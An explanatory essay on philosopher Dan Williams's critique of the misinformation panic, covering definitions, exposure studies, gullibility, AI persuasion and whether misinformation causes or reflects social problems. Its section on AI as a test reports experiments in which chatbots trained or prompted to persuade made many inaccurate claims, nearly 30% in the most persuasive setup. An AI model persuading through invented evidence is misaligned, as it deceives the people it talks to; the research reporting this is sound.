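# Dan Williams's critique of the misinformation panic and of misinformation research

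## The alarm about misinformation and Williams's objection to it

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not the person spreading it means to deceive. After 2016, it became a major concern in politics, journalism and social science in Western democracies, and a research field grew up to measure and counter it. Dan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Sussex who writes the newsletter Conspicuous Cognition, is a prominent critic of that concern and of parts of the research. He thinks most people in these countries see little outright falsehood, are harder to fool than alarmed observers suppose, and hold mistaken beliefs that usually have deeper causes. He also doubts that researchers can sort misleading content from the rest without bringing in their own politics. Misinformation researchers, including the psychologists Sander van der Linden and Stephan Lewandowsky,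 reply that the harm is real and that the science is good enough to act on.

### What the words cover

Most scholars accept "false or misleading" as a minimum definition of misinformation but disagree about nearly everything else. *Contesting Authority to Adjudicate Misinformation* (2025), a study of the politics of the debate, lists some of the open questions: whether the word should cover offline as well as online talk, whether it implies anything about the speaker's intentions, and whether the effect on the audience matters.

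Undark's podcast episode *Is the Misinformation Crisis Overblown?* (2024) follows van der Linden in defining disinformation as misinformation plus the intent to deceive or harm people, and propaganda as disinformation that promotes a political or corporate agenda. By these definitions, a parent who believes and forwards a false rumour that a vaccine contains a tracking chip spreads misinformation, while someone who invents the rumour to sell a rival remedy spreads disinformation.

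Narrowly defined, misinformation means clear, checkable falsehood, such as the fabricated 2016 story that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump. A broader definition includes anything that misleads, even true facts that a writer has selected or framed badly. Williams gives the example of the gender pay gap. It may be accurate that women earn 85 cents on average for every dollar a man earns, but that average doesn't account for occupation, experience or working hours. A reporter who presents it as the gap between men and women in the same job therefore misleads readers.

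Many researchers reasonably want the broad definition. The computational social scientist Jevin West told the Pulitzer Center that plenty of true statements are completely misleading and ought to count as misinformation. But somebody then has to judge what is misleading. Kasisomayajula Viswanath, a Harvard researcher who chairs a committee that has worked on a definition, said an early attempt was "information that counters the scientific consensus". He said this raised the questions of when a consensus exists and when a scientist may legitimately dissent from it. Jennifer Allen and David Rand, who study misinformation, wrote in Scientific American that researchers who stick to obviously false claims escape criticism from reviewers but miss most of the problem, while those who study misleading content expose themselves to charges of bias.

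Keeping the two definitions separate matters because the same sentence can be true under one and false under the other. Misinformation is rare if the term covers only fabricated stories, but there is a great deal of it, some in respectable newspapers, if the term also covers slanted but accurate reporting.

### How the alarm grew

In 2015, after Russia annexed Crimea, the European Union set up its East StratCom Task Force to forecast and answer Russian disinformation. The British vote to leave the EU and Trump's election, both in 2016, brought the subject to the general public. Oxford Dictionaries made "post-truth" its word of the year. Barack Obama, at a press conference with Angela Merkel, called misinformation a threat to democratic freedoms, and Hillary Clinton called fake news an "epidemic". *Contesting Authority to Adjudicate Misinformation* recounts that the concern was strongest at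 first among Democrats, since both results had favoured the right, but that Republican senators such as John McCain soon shared it. Media mentions of "fake news" and Google searches for it rose sharply from early 2017. "Misinformation" became the preferred word from 2019, and its use peaked in the second half of 2022.

The pandemic revived the alarm. In 2020 the director-general of the World Health Organization said the world was fighting an "infodemic" alongside the virus, a remark Williams often quotes as an example of the thinking he opposes. By December 2021 the United Nations had adopted a resolution on countering disinformation.

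The public shared the worry. In a 2018 Eurobarometer survey, 85% of respondents called online fake news a problem in their country and 83% called it a problem for democracy. In a 2022 Pew survey of several countries, 70% considered the spread of false information online a major threat. Williams treats polls like these as symptoms of a panic, but the results would look much the same if the danger were real, so they can't show whether he is right.

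Academic research followed a similar pattern. Psychologists, political scientists, economists and computational social scientists first produced many studies of how susceptible people are to false news, then proposed many remedies. Doubts about both the studies and the remedies came later, some from researchers in the same departments.

The World Economic Forum's Global Risks Report is based on a survey of experts, policy-makers and business leaders, who judge how severe various risks will be over two years and over ten. In 2024, nearly 1,500 respondents ranked misinformation and disinformation first over two years, ahead of extreme weather and societal polarization. *How to navigate an era of disruption, disinformation, and division* (Zahidi, 2024) attributes the result to the spread of tools for making synthetic content and to elections in which nearly four billion people could vote. The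 risk ranked first again in 2025, as Thomas reported for Euronews in *Misinformation is the biggest short-term risk to the world, says WEF*.

In 2026 misinformation slipped to second place in the World Economic Forum's two-year risk ranking. The *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) put geoeconomic confrontation first, meaning conflict waged through trade, investment and supply chains. That risk had risen eight positions in a year, which probably explains the change better than any loss of interest in misinformation. In the ten-year ranking, misinformation rose to fourth place, from fifth in 2024 and 2025, according to Elsner's *These are the top 10 risks in 2026* (2026).

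The ranking records what well-placed people fear. It does not measure how much false content circulates or what that content does to anyone. Misinformation researchers have nonetheless relied on it. Lewandowsky, van der Linden and Norman (2024), in *Disinformation Is the Real Threat to Democracy and Public Health*, took the 2024 result as a sign that the world should prepare at once for that year's elections. They added that it was disingenuous to dismiss the report as one more attempt at censorship. They may be right about that, but one can reject the censorship charge and still think that the respondents overrated the risk.

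### Williams's writings on the subject

Williams came to misinformation from the philosophy of belief, and in particular from the question of why people hold false beliefs that serve them well. In *The marketplace of rationalizations*, which the journal Economics & Philosophy published online in March 2022, he argues that pundits and media outlets compete to supply justifications for what people already want to believe. He described the paper as "verbal and speculative" and wrote that several of its ideas need more empirical research.

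That September, Williams (2022) used the idea to criticize the alarm about misinformation in *The focus on misinformation leads to a profound misunderstanding*, a post on a London School of Economics blog. He judged the "misinformation panic" "largely misguided", though he began with the reasons it is understandable: populist leaders tell flagrant lies, many people are deeply misinformed, social media lets information travel fast, and some research shows fake news spreading at an alarming rate.

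Williams's 2023 essay in *Boston Review* argued against van der Linden, whose book *Foolproof* compares misinformation to a viral infection. The book's proposed vaccine is inoculation, or prebunking, which means showing people weakened examples of manipulation so that they resist it later. In December 2023, in an essay for the website of the Institute of Art and Ideas (IAI), Williams extended his criticism to the general view of misinformation as a disease of society. He argued that misinformation is often a symptom of deeper problems, and that debunking and censorship will disappoint those who expect a cure from them.

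In January 2024 Williams began using his newsletter to criticise the research as well as the alarm, arguing that a neutral science of misleading content is impossible. In 2025 he also criticised the institutions that had raised the alarm. *How to Confront Highbrow Misinformation*, which the magazine Persuasion adapted from the newsletter, borrows the philosopher Joseph Heath's phrase "highbrow misinformation" for misleading content from respected institutions, usually produced by selection and framing. The Network Science Institute at Northeastern University, whose field includes the study of how information spreads, scheduled him to speak in its Misinformation Speaker Series on 7 May 2026. The institute titled the talk *The Focus on Misinformation in Science and Society* (Williams, 2026), and the expected audience was of the kind he had been criticising for four years.

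### What the two sides hold

Williams disputes the three claims that he thinks make up the standard story about misinformation: that it is widespread, that it is much worse than it used to be, and that it drives worrying political trends. In the London School of Economics post, he wrote that falsehood makes up a minimal share of what most people read and watch, that conspiracy theorising does not seem to have increased, and that the heavy consumers of misinformation are largely people who were already partisans or dogmatists. He also argues that correcting a false belief often does little to change what the person does, and that, if anything, people trust reliable sources too little. He finds the standard story self-serving because it lets established institutions blame populism on manipulation and overlook their own part in it.

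Other researchers share Williams's view. Altay, Berriche and Acerbi (2023) argue that alarmist accounts of online misinformation persist although the evidence shows that people overstate both its prevalence and its impact. They point out that the internet is full of memes and entertainment and contains rather little news. Williams also draws on the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who argues that people are much less gullible than is commonly believed. Researchers at New York University argued in *We Failed The Misinformation Fight. Now What?* (Noema, 2025) that the field had overstated the role of online misinformation in politics and neglected much of what scholars know about how communication works.

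The researchers on the other side think this argument changes the subject. In *How to address misinformation*, van der Linden and McIntyre (2025) call it a sleight of hand to point to distrust, polarization or economic inequality as the real problem. The essay, published in Time, holds that societies can deal with misinformation reliably without censoring anyone. They write that misinformation can literally kill people, and they cite patients who refused life-saving treatment because they believed conspiracy theories about vaccines, as well as an unvaccinated child in Texas who had recently died of measles. These cases show that false beliefs can have terrible consequences, but they don't show how many people came to such a belief because of something they read and how many were looking for a reason to refuse.

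Tay, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2024), in *Thinking clearly about misinformation*, are more conciliatory. They call the choice between treating misinformation as a cause and as a symptom a false dichotomy, and ask researchers to distinguish the dimensions of misinformation before making claims about it. They concede that other social problems may contribute to misinformation, but deny that this makes it harmless.

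The sides therefore part on three points:

- how common misinformation is, and how easily it persuades people;
- whether it causes social problems or merely reflects them;
- whether anyone can identify it neutrally.

The answer to one of these questions limits the answers to the others. For example, if false content seldom changes minds, it can hardly be a major cause of populism. If the broad definition of misinformation is right, the figures on how rarely people see fabricated news are much less relevant, and it becomes urgent to settle who decides what counts as misinformation.

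### The political campaign against the researchers

A political dispute has run alongside the scholarly one, and outsiders easily confuse the two. *Contesting Authority to Adjudicate Misinformation* distinguishes three coalitions. "Incumbents" are the officials, journalists, fact-checkers and academics who defined misinformation as a threat. "Challengers", mostly on the populist right, reject the incumbents' authority altogether and accuse them of censoring conservatives. "Skeptics" are mostly scholars who share the incumbents' liberal-democratic values but doubt their evidence, neutrality or sense of proportion. Challengers and skeptics can sound alike because both say the threat is exaggerated, but skeptics reject what they see as the challengers' bad faith and bullying.

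In the United States, the challengers had the backing of Republican legislators, led by Jim Jordan, Ted Cruz and Josh Hawley, who became convinced that liberals in universities and Silicon Valley were conspiring to silence conservatives. Lawsuits and congressional investigations of academic misinformation experts followed. Allen and Rand blame the censorship accusations for the effective shutdown of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a leading centre for research on false content online, and for attacks on researchers at the University of Washington.

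Social media companies at first dismissed the problem, then spent heavily on content moderation, then drew back as political pressure grew and investment in technology fell. After buying Twitter, Elon Musk became perhaps the challengers' most prominent spokesman. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States, saying the fact-checkers were too politically biased. Van der Linden and McIntyre reply that an individual fact-checker may well be biased, but that the evidence strongly contradicts the charge against the industry as a whole.

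*U.S. democracy doesn't require the truth police*, an August 2026 editorial in the Tribune Chronicle, repeats the accusation, charging that platforms, sometimes under federal pressure, used a "supposed crisis" to justify censorship. It cites a three-month experiment on nearly 16,000 Facebook and Instagram users, which found that exposure to misinformation had very little effect on American voters in 2020. The experiment is relevant to whether moderation was worth the effort, but whether it amounted to censorship depends on who demanded the removals and what pressure they applied.

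Critics outside universities often use the same arguments as the scholars. The *Misleading Panic over Misinformation*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the term is poorly defined, that meaningful misinformation is a small part of online content, and that the alarm resembles earlier moral panics about technology. Williams would agree with most of that. Others use his arguments to draw conclusions that he does not. *Do Conservative Misinformation Experts Exist?*, a polemical blog post in The Daily Declaration, quotes his argument about definitions at length, presents it as demolishing a "misinformation industrial complex", and ends with its author deciding to trust his gut and independent journalists.

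Williams concludes nearly the opposite. In the Persuasion essay, he argues that most of what anyone knows about the failures of established institutions comes from experts and journalists who work inside them. He says that alternative media have built nothing comparable and have mostly given up on uncovering and reporting knowledge. He wants universities and newspapers to become more ideologically diverse and more honest, and calls them "our only hope for acquiring knowledge" in complex modern societies.

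## How much misinformation people see, and how easily they believe it

Williams argues that in the Western countries researchers have studied well, most people see little misinformation under the narrow definition. He wrote in Boston Review that the great majority of people there get their news from mainstream, largely reliable sources. But he calls misinformation under the broad definition "utterly ubiquitous".

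### The exposure studies

The figure that skeptics cite most comes from Jennifer Allen and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem*. They combined records of Americans' television, computer and phone use, and found that fake news sites accounted for 0.15% of daily media consumption. News of every kind made up only about 14%, so fake news was roughly one hundredth of the news people consumed.

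French researchers got a similar figure. Over 30 days, participants spent 0.16% of their time online on unreliable sources, and 61% visited none. But news took up only 3% of their time online, so unreliable sources made up about 5% of their news. The comparison between the two studies is rough because they used different lists of unreliable sources. Still, the share will always look smaller when it is measured against all screen time rather than news alone.

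*Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) matched Twitter accounts to voter records, which gave a sample of 16,442 registered voters, according to Sloat's article on the study in Inverse. Fake news made up nearly 6% of the news these people consumed, but 1% of them accounted for 80% of the exposures and 0.1% did nearly 80% of the sharing. The people most likely to engage with it were older, conservative and deeply interested in political news.

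Altay, Berriche and Acerbi drew on this work in *Misinformation on Misinformation*, which lists six common misconceptions. Three concern how much misinformation circulates:

- **Misinformation is just a social media problem.** Researchers study social media because the data are convenient. In May 2022, Google Scholar listed 578 papers with "fake news" and "social media" in the title, and seven with "fake news" and "television".
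- **The internet is rife with it.** The top 20 fake stories of the 2016 campaign drew nearly nine million shares, reactions and comments on Facebook. If each of Facebook's 1.5 billion users had done just one thing a week on the site, that would still be only 0.042% of their activity.
- **Falsehoods spread faster than the truth.** The famous 2018 study behind this claim compared only stories that fact-checkers had examined. It left out the mass of uncontested news, some of which spreads extremely fast, such as a royal wedding.

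The other three misconceptions concern what misinformation does to people. One is that people believe whatever they see online, but they often share false stories as a joke or to show which side they are on. Another is that large numbers of people are misinformed. Surveys can exaggerate the number by leaving out a "don't know" option, and Luskin and colleagues found that more than 90% of the 180 media surveys they examined did so. In their own test, 25% of respondents gave a wrong answer without that option and 16% with it, and only 5% were confident in their wrong answer. People who joke or answer carelessly also distort surveys. In one survey during the pandemic, 4% of Americans reported drinking or gargling diluted bleach, but when other researchers repeated the survey, the people who reported this also tended to give impossible answers, such as that they had recently had a fatal heart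 attack.

The last misconception is that misinformation strongly changes behaviour. After a rumour spread that Barack Obama was a Muslim, more people believed it. But almost all the new believers already disliked him, and the rumour had no measurable effect on intentions to vote for him.

### Newer measurements and the objections

Altay and his co-authors published in 2023 using exposure data that were mostly several years old, but some newer measurements agree with them. In a study reported in HealthDay's *Exposure to low credibility health content limited but increases with age* (2026), Lyons and colleagues linked 1,059 American adults' survey answers to records of their web browsing and YouTube use. They found little exposure to low-credibility health content overall, but more among older people and those who already believed inaccurate health claims. But researchers who followed 642 Facebook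 users for twelve weeks traced 5.9% of the news in their feeds to sources with a record of misinformation, a larger share than in the news these users chose to read elsewhere.

Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* reports much higher numbers. In October 2025, this fact-checking organization and its partners sampled posts from six platforms in France, Spain, Poland and Slovakia, giving more weight to posts that more people had seen. Professional fact-checkers rated about 25% of the TikTok posts false or misleading, compared with 15% on Facebook, 12% on YouTube, 11% on X, 8% on Instagram and 1% on LinkedIn. On X and YouTube, low-credibility accounts drew roughly ten times as many interactions per post as high-credibility accounts with the same number of followers.

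These percentages conflict with the older ones less than they seem to. Science Feedback sampled posts about selected topics of public interest, such as health and the war in Ukraine, and most of what people watch on TikTok is about other things. If one video in twenty concerned such a topic, a 25% rate would amount to a little over 1% of viewing. But the 25% rate is the relevant one for someone who goes to TikTok to learn about a vaccine, because they are looking at the kind of posts that the fact-checkers sampled.

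People's own reports are poor evidence of how much misinformation they see. In Statistics Canada's *Shifting perceptions of misinformation in Canada* (2026), 80% of Canadians reported seeing online news at least once a month that they suspected was false, misleading or inaccurate, but some of those stories may have been accurate. People can also misremember what they have seen. When economists asked Americans about fake stories from the 2016 campaign, 15% recalled seeing stories that had actually circulated, and 14% recalled seeing "placebo" stories that the economists had invented.

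The claim that misinformation is rare faces better objections. A small share can still do damage, as Altay, Berriche and Acerbi concede, and consumption is so concentrated that almost nobody consumes the average amount. In a country of 50 million adults, the heaviest-consuming 1% would be half a million people, more than enough for a violent movement. Williams replies that these people are mostly committed partisans and conspiracy theorists already. That may be true, but it explains little about how they became so. The data also come largely from rich democracies, and the same percentages may not hold in India or Brazil.

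The way studies count misinformation is a more serious weakness. Most exposure studies classify whole websites as reliable or unreliable, so a politician's false claim on an ordinary news programme counts as reliable news, and a meme or a message in a family chat doesn't count at all. Altay himself told PsyPost, in *New research highlights the misinformation on misinformation research*, that researchers still know very little about misinformation on television and in memes. Classifying websites is also a worse way to measure exposure now than it was in 2016, because people's news habits have changed. According to EMARKETER's *Social platforms overtake news sites, redefining digital media reach*, the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey was the first to find that more people worldwide get news from social media and video networks (54%) than from news organizations' own sites and apps (51%).

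Most people in the countries studied rarely see fabricated news from disreputable websites, but nobody has measured well how common false claims are in general.

### What follows if misinformation is rare

If most news is reliable, helping people believe reliable news might do more good than stopping them from believing misinformation. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022), in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*, tested this idea with a simulation. They gave 1,000 simulated people a stream of news items, 5% of them misinformation and the rest reliable. Drawing on earlier experiments, they assumed that people accept about 30% of the misinformation and 60% of the reliable items. They scored the overall quality of the information environment by subtracting the number of misinformation items people accepted from the number of reliable items they accepted, and expressing the result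 as a percentage of all items.

Anyone can check the result by hand. At the start the score is

100 × (0.95 × 0.60 − 0.05 × 0.30) = 55.5.

If people accept no misinformation, the second term is zero and the score rises by 1.5 to 57.0. Each extra percentage point of belief in reliable news adds 0.95, so raising that belief from 60% to about 61.6% raises the score as much as eliminating belief in misinformation.

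Acerbi and colleagues write that one point is enough at any realistic level of misinformation, from 1% to 5%. With their own parameters, it is enough only up to about 3.2%. Some of their other figures are also a little low. For instance, if people accepted 90% of misinformation instead of 30%, matching its elimination would take about 4.7 points, not the four they give. Rounding or random variation between runs may explain the differences, which are too small to affect the argument.

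The assumption that every item counts equally in the score matters more. It gives a false story about a celebrity the same weight as a false story about insulin. If accepting a piece of misinformation did ten times as much harm as accepting a reliable item did good, trust in reliable news would have to rise by nearly 16 points to match the effect of eliminating misinformation, and few people know how to achieve that. Acerbi and colleagues answer that a reliable item could counter each piece of misinformation, so correcting a very harmful falsehood would be very valuable. But a correction has that value only if it reaches the person who believed the falsehood, and corrections often reach a different audience.

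They also tried versions of the model in which accepting misinformation makes people distrust reliable news, or makes misinformation more common. Misinformation came to dominate the supply only when its effect was about a hundred times stronger than the matching effect of reliable news. The model can't show which goal is easier to reach, because it compares imaginary interventions and leaves out their cost. The paper reports that credibility labels on news sources, one way of building trust, have often had no effect.

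### Are people gullible?

Williams thinks people don't simply believe whatever they come across. If they did, even rare falsehoods would matter. He relies on Hugo Mercier's book *Not Born Yesterday* and on the idea of epistemic vigilance, which Mercier developed with Dan Sperber and others. On this account, people evolved mental mechanisms for checking what others tell them because being deceived has always been harmful.

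In a 2024 interview, Hear This Idea's *Dan Williams on How Persuasion Works*, Williams explained how people decide whether to believe a message. They compare it with what they already believe and, by default, reject it if it conflicts. A good argument or trust in the source can overcome this default. Trust depends on whether the speaker is likely to know about the topic and whether the speaker's interests match the listener's. Williams trusts his mother, for example, but not when he is playing poker against her. Trust also builds slowly and is easily lost, so a source caught lying has less influence later. On this account, people will often be too stubborn and reject accurate information from sources they wrongly distrust.

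Williams uses the Korean War as a historical example. When it ended in 1953, some American prisoners chose to go to China instead of home, and the American public concluded that the Chinese had brainwashed them with propaganda, solitary confinement and sleep deprivation. In Boston Review, Williams points out that only 21 of the thousands of prisoners defected, about half a percent, and that many of the defectors probably feared a court martial at home for collaborating with their captors.

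The example refutes the idea of brainwashing, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary persuasion. Abandoning one's country is extreme, and a prisoner could change many of his views without doing it. The figures Mercier's side uses in its own simulation are less reassuring. If people accept three in ten fake headlines in experiments, their vigilance fails fairly often. They also reject four in ten true headlines, which fits Williams's view that excessive doubt is the larger problem.

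Altay and Acerbi (2023) surveyed people in Britain and the United States and found that the best predictor of how dangerous respondents considered misinformation was the belief that others are more vulnerable to it than they are. This belief, which psychologists call the third-person effect, helps to explain the alarm about misinformation but doesn't show that the alarm is mistaken. A small minority consumes most of the fake news, so most people would be right to think that some others are more exposed than they are.

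The effect of repetition is harder to fit into Mercier's account. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people rate a statement as more likely to be true when they have seen or heard it before. Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018) found the same for fake news headlines. A single earlier exposure made a headline seem more accurate, even when it carried a warning that fact-checkers disputed it or went against the reader's politics. Familiarity is neither an argument nor a reason to trust the source, so a vigilant reader ought to ignore it. The effect is small, though, and did not appear for completely implausible claims, such as the claim that the earth is a perfect square. Most people never see fabricated stories even once, so repetition probably matters less for those than for doubtful claims that politicians and broadcasters repeat every week.

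### AI as a test of the argument

Williams argued in his newsletter that disinformation made with generative AI was probably not a major threat to Western democracies. He wrote that the internet already holds more false content than anyone can read, but propagandists lack an audience that trusts them. He added that governments and established media would have better AI than their opponents, so he worried more that AI would entrench official narratives.

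In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) addressed fears that AI would make misinformation more plentiful, better made and more personalized. They argued that more misinformation would change little, because demand limits how much people consume. They also argued that people who rarely see misinformation would not see it even if it were better made, and that AI could improve reliable news as well. Because misinformation is so rare, they calculated, its appeal would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to tip the balance in its favor. They found little evidence that personalized messages persuade much better than generic ones, and set aside as "entirely speculative" the possibility of chatbots forming relationships with people and then feeding them misinformation.

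Researchers soon began testing the effects of talking to a persuasive chatbot. In an encouraging early study, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had people who believed conspiracy theories discuss them with GPT-4 Turbo. Participants' belief fell by about 20% on average and showed no sign of recovery two months later.

The larger experiments of 2025 were more troubling. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with one of 19 AI models. Personalization made little difference, as Simon, Altay and Mercier had expected. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and changing its instructions increased it by up to 27%. The most effective instruction was to give people a lot of facts and evidence. The most persuasive combination moved opinions by about 16 points on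 a 100-point scale, and 36% to 42% of a conversation's effect remained after a month.

Many of those facts were wrong. The researchers checked more than 466,000 claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. With the most persuasive combination of methods, nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments around real elections. Before the 2024 American presidential election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved Trump supporters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by around ten points. In *Language models are persuasive*, the psychologist Stafford finds this reassuring because the American chatbots relied most on politeness and evidence, though he grants that the researchers had told them to argue respectfully. In *Political persuasion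 by artificial intelligence*, a 2025 commentary in Science, Argyle takes the large studies as a sign of an extensive misinformation threat.

Williams was right about how AI persuasion would work, but too confident about its limits. He told Hear This Idea that it would probably hit a ceiling fairly soon, because a persuader has to find good evidence and arguments. A chatbot that can invent plausible evidence doesn't have to find any, and the person talking to it can rarely check a dozen statistics mid-conversation. Epistemic vigilance offers little protection against this, because the false claims are presented as evidence, which is what vigilant people ask for.

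His other argument, that reaching people is the difficult part, has held up better. Participants in the chatbot experiments had agreed to talk to a chatbot about politics, but few voters would agree to talk to a propagandist's chatbot. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, reports two experiments in which chatbot persuasion cost an estimated $48 to $75 per voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning, and was equally effective. But the traditional methods could still reach more people. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will continue to consume little political news, and that lasting changes in opinion will remain hard to produce at scale.

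People do choose to use general-purpose chatbots, and 10% of respondents to the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey used one for news every week. Williams is hopeful about this. In a March 2026 essay, quoted in Roper's *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (2026), he calls large language models a "technocratising force" that moves influence back towards experts after social media had moved it away. According to Hvylya's *Philosopher explained how LLMs could undo the damage of a decade*, he also calls the thesis "highly speculative" and says it rests mainly on his own use of the models. He has reason to be cautious, because in the persuasion experiments the same kind of model became less accurate once researchers trained or instructed it to persuade people.

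## Whether misinformation causes social problems or reflects them

Williams argues in *Misinformation is the symptom not the disease* that the usual alarm about misinformation often gets cause and effect backwards. People who raise this alarm think that others read false content, come to believe it, and then refuse vaccines or vote for demagogues.

Williams's argument starts from the distrust many people feel towards scientists, journalists and governments, which he explains in several ways. Some people are suspicious by temperament. Some institutions have told "noble lies" to manage the public, or have dismissed reasonable ideas as conspiracy theories. And some people feel, often rightly, that they have no influence. Polarization also plays a part, because people who identify strongly with one party want to think well of it and badly of its opponents. People who distrust the health authorities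 or dislike the other party will welcome stories that discredit them, and others can earn money or admiration by providing those stories. If a platform deletes the stories, the distrust and hostility remain, and people can still benefit from writing more.

### The marketplace of rationalizations

Williams explained how such demand creates its own supply in his 2022 paper on the marketplace of rationalizations. The paper builds on research into motivated reasoning, in which people steer their thinking towards conclusions they want to reach. A belief can be attractive for reasons unrelated to its truth. It may be comforting, or it may show friends and allies that the believer is loyal. But people can't believe things at will. No bribe would make someone sincerely believe that two and two make five. People need reasons that seem good, and Williams calls this need the rationalization constraint.

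Psychologists have mostly studied how individuals find reasons for what they want to believe, for example by avoiding unwelcome evidence. Williams adds that other people can supply those reasons. When millions want the same belief, someone can benefit from specialising in justifying it. Williams uses "rationalization" to mean information that somebody has produced or selected to support a belief that people want for reasons other than its truth. In return, consumers provide subscriptions, attention that the producer can sell to advertisers, and prestige, which helps to explain why so many people write partisan posts without being paid. Neither side has to see this as an exchange, since viewers think they are watching the news and presenters may well think they are reporting it.

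American cable news is Williams's main example. In the middle of the twentieth century, the two parties overlapped a good deal, and most people got their political news from a handful of fairly neutral channels. Then conservatives sorted themselves into the Republican Party and liberals into the Democratic Party, and party loyalty came to line up with race, religion and region. More voters now wanted to hear that the other party was dangerous, and cable and satellite made room for channels that would tell them so. Williams also mentions the 1987 end of the Fairness Doctrine, which had required broadcasters to air contrasting views, though it never applied to cable channels. Fox News started in the 1990s with a strategy of serving conservatives, and its regular audience grew by about half between 2000 and 2004 while its cable rivals' audiences did not grow. In 2006 MSNBC stopped aiming for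 the political centre and began to serve Democrats in the same way.

Producers in this market rarely need to lie. Williams, writing for the London School of Economics, compared the best of them to defence lawyers, who have to respect the facts but arrange them to suit the client. Newspapers with mostly Democratic readers, for instance, give more space to Republican scandals, and vice versa, though every story may be accurate. Williams uses this selective coverage to explain why people can be badly misinformed even though they see few outright falsehoods.

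Williams has some good evidence that demand matters. Gentzkow and Shapiro found that an American newspaper's slant follows the politics of its readers. After they allowed for readers' politics and geography, two papers with the same owner were no more alike than two picked at random. In another study, both liberals and conservatives gave up money to avoid reading the other side's arguments. When fact-checkers corrected claims that favoured a politician, supporters often accepted the correction but supported the politician just as much, which suggests that the claims were not the reason for their support.

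Williams admits that the influence probably runs both ways, since a channel that makes its viewers angrier also increases their demand for its coverage. He thinks demand mostly came first, because strongly partisan news is missing from countries without polarized voters and was missing from the United States before its voters polarized. The American evidence is weaker than it looks, because mid-century viewers had few channels and regulators restricted what those channels could do. The absence of partisan news may therefore have been due to limited supply as much as to low demand.

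Williams expects little from debunking and censorship because, on this theory, people who have one justification corrected will look for another. He also thinks that policing misinformation can make distrust worse. In the political scientist Yascha Mounk's interview *Dan Williams on Misinformation*, he said that institutions seem hypocritical when they pursue their opponents' misleading claims and overlook their own, above all to the people they most need to reach. He would rather ask why people are so attached to certain narratives, and which social and economic conditions weaken that attachment.

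Facebook's attempt to remove vaccine misinformation during the pandemic went roughly as Williams would have predicted. *The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture* (2023) compared trends before and after the company changed its rules. Facebook removed some anti-vaccine content, but the researchers saw no fall in overall engagement with it, and the content that remained became more misleading and more politically polarized. Facebook also removed some pro-vaccine content. Persistent demand for anti-vaccine content would explain these results, but so would poor enforcement or a platform design that helps people find what moderators are trying to remove.

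### The counterfactual reply

Tay and colleagues attribute the symptom view to the communication researchers Jungherr and Schroeder and don't mention Williams, but their reply bears on his argument too. It relies on a standard test of causation, by which one thing causes another if removing the first, and changing nothing else, would have changed the second. By this test, if misinformation were merely a symptom, a world without it would otherwise be just like ours.

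They find that implausible, and they are surely right. Some false beliefs, such as superstitions and stereotypes, can arise without anyone spreading a false report. But few parents would have come to believe on their own that the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism. That belief spread after the media widely covered fraudulent research.

Tay and colleagues add that a symptom can have effects of its own. Distrust makes people more receptive to misinformation, which deepens their distrust, and the cycle can repeat. An event can also have more than one cause. A house fire started by a match also needs oxygen, but we blame the fire on the match because oxygen is always present and the person who struck the match should have expected it. Similarly, they argue, people who spread false claims about vaccines can't excuse themselves by pointing out that their audience already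 distrusted doctors.

The reply refutes the claim that misinformation is *merely* a symptom, but Williams says it is *often* one, which is compatible with the reply. Besides, governments and platforms can remove only some misinformation. If other suppliers fill the gap, removing it may achieve little, even though misinformation as a whole does great harm.

The comparison with the match can also support Williams's view. Oxygen is a poor explanation for a fire because it is everywhere, and misinformation may be a poor explanation for false beliefs for the same reason. Anyone with a phone can now find the claim that vaccines are dangerous, yet only some people believe it, perhaps mainly because of whom they trust. Distrust would then be the match. Misinformation explains more when a claim is new and suddenly gets wide publicity, as the claim linking vaccines to autism did after Andrew Wakefield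 published his paper in The Lancet in 1998.

Mercier and van der Linden argued about Wakefield's 1998 paper on Undark's podcast. Mercier said that parents are naturally reluctant to have something derived from a disease injected into a healthy baby, so they look for claims that justify their reluctance. He said that MMR vaccination dipped slightly while doctors took the paper seriously, and didn't drop at all once the media covered it heavily. Van der Linden replied that the paper had caused a massive drop. They were partly talking about different countries. Mercier had American research in mind, while in England the share of two-year-olds with the vaccine fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to about 80% in 2003–04. Natural reluctance can't explain that fall by itself, because parents were just as reluctant before the paper, and about other vaccines too. The British episode is one of the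 clearest cases of a false claim causing harm.

### Evidence from public health

Even so, it is unclear how much misinformation usually changes what people do. In *(Why) Is Misinformation a Problem?*, Adams, Osman and colleagues (2023) examined 149 articles that discuss the causes or effects of misinformation. They think much of the debate assumes, without saying so, that misinformation must cause harmful behaviour because experiments show that it changes beliefs, and beliefs affect behaviour. The step from beliefs to behaviour is shaky, since people often fail to act on their beliefs or even on their intentions. Health campaigners know that accurate information is seldom enough to change a habit, and Adams and colleagues ask why false information should be so much more powerful.

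They accept only one of the studies they cite on misinformation and behaviour as showing a causal effect, and that experiment measured how fast people tapped their fingers after seeing fake news. Most of the others measured what people said they intended to do, or showed that misinformation and bad behaviour occurred together.

Studies of cable television come closer to showing whether misinformation causes social problems. Fox viewers differ from other people to begin with, so comparing the two groups would prove little. But Fox's channel number varies from place to place for reasons that have little to do with local politics, and people watch a channel more when its number is low. Researchers can therefore compare places where demand for Fox was similar but its channel number was different. Tay and colleagues cite a study of this kind which found that exposure to unreliable news reduced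 social distancing early in the pandemic. Pinna and colleagues (2022) used the same method and found that Fox lowered vaccination rates from May 2021, mainly among people under 65. They found no such effect for CNN or MSNBC.

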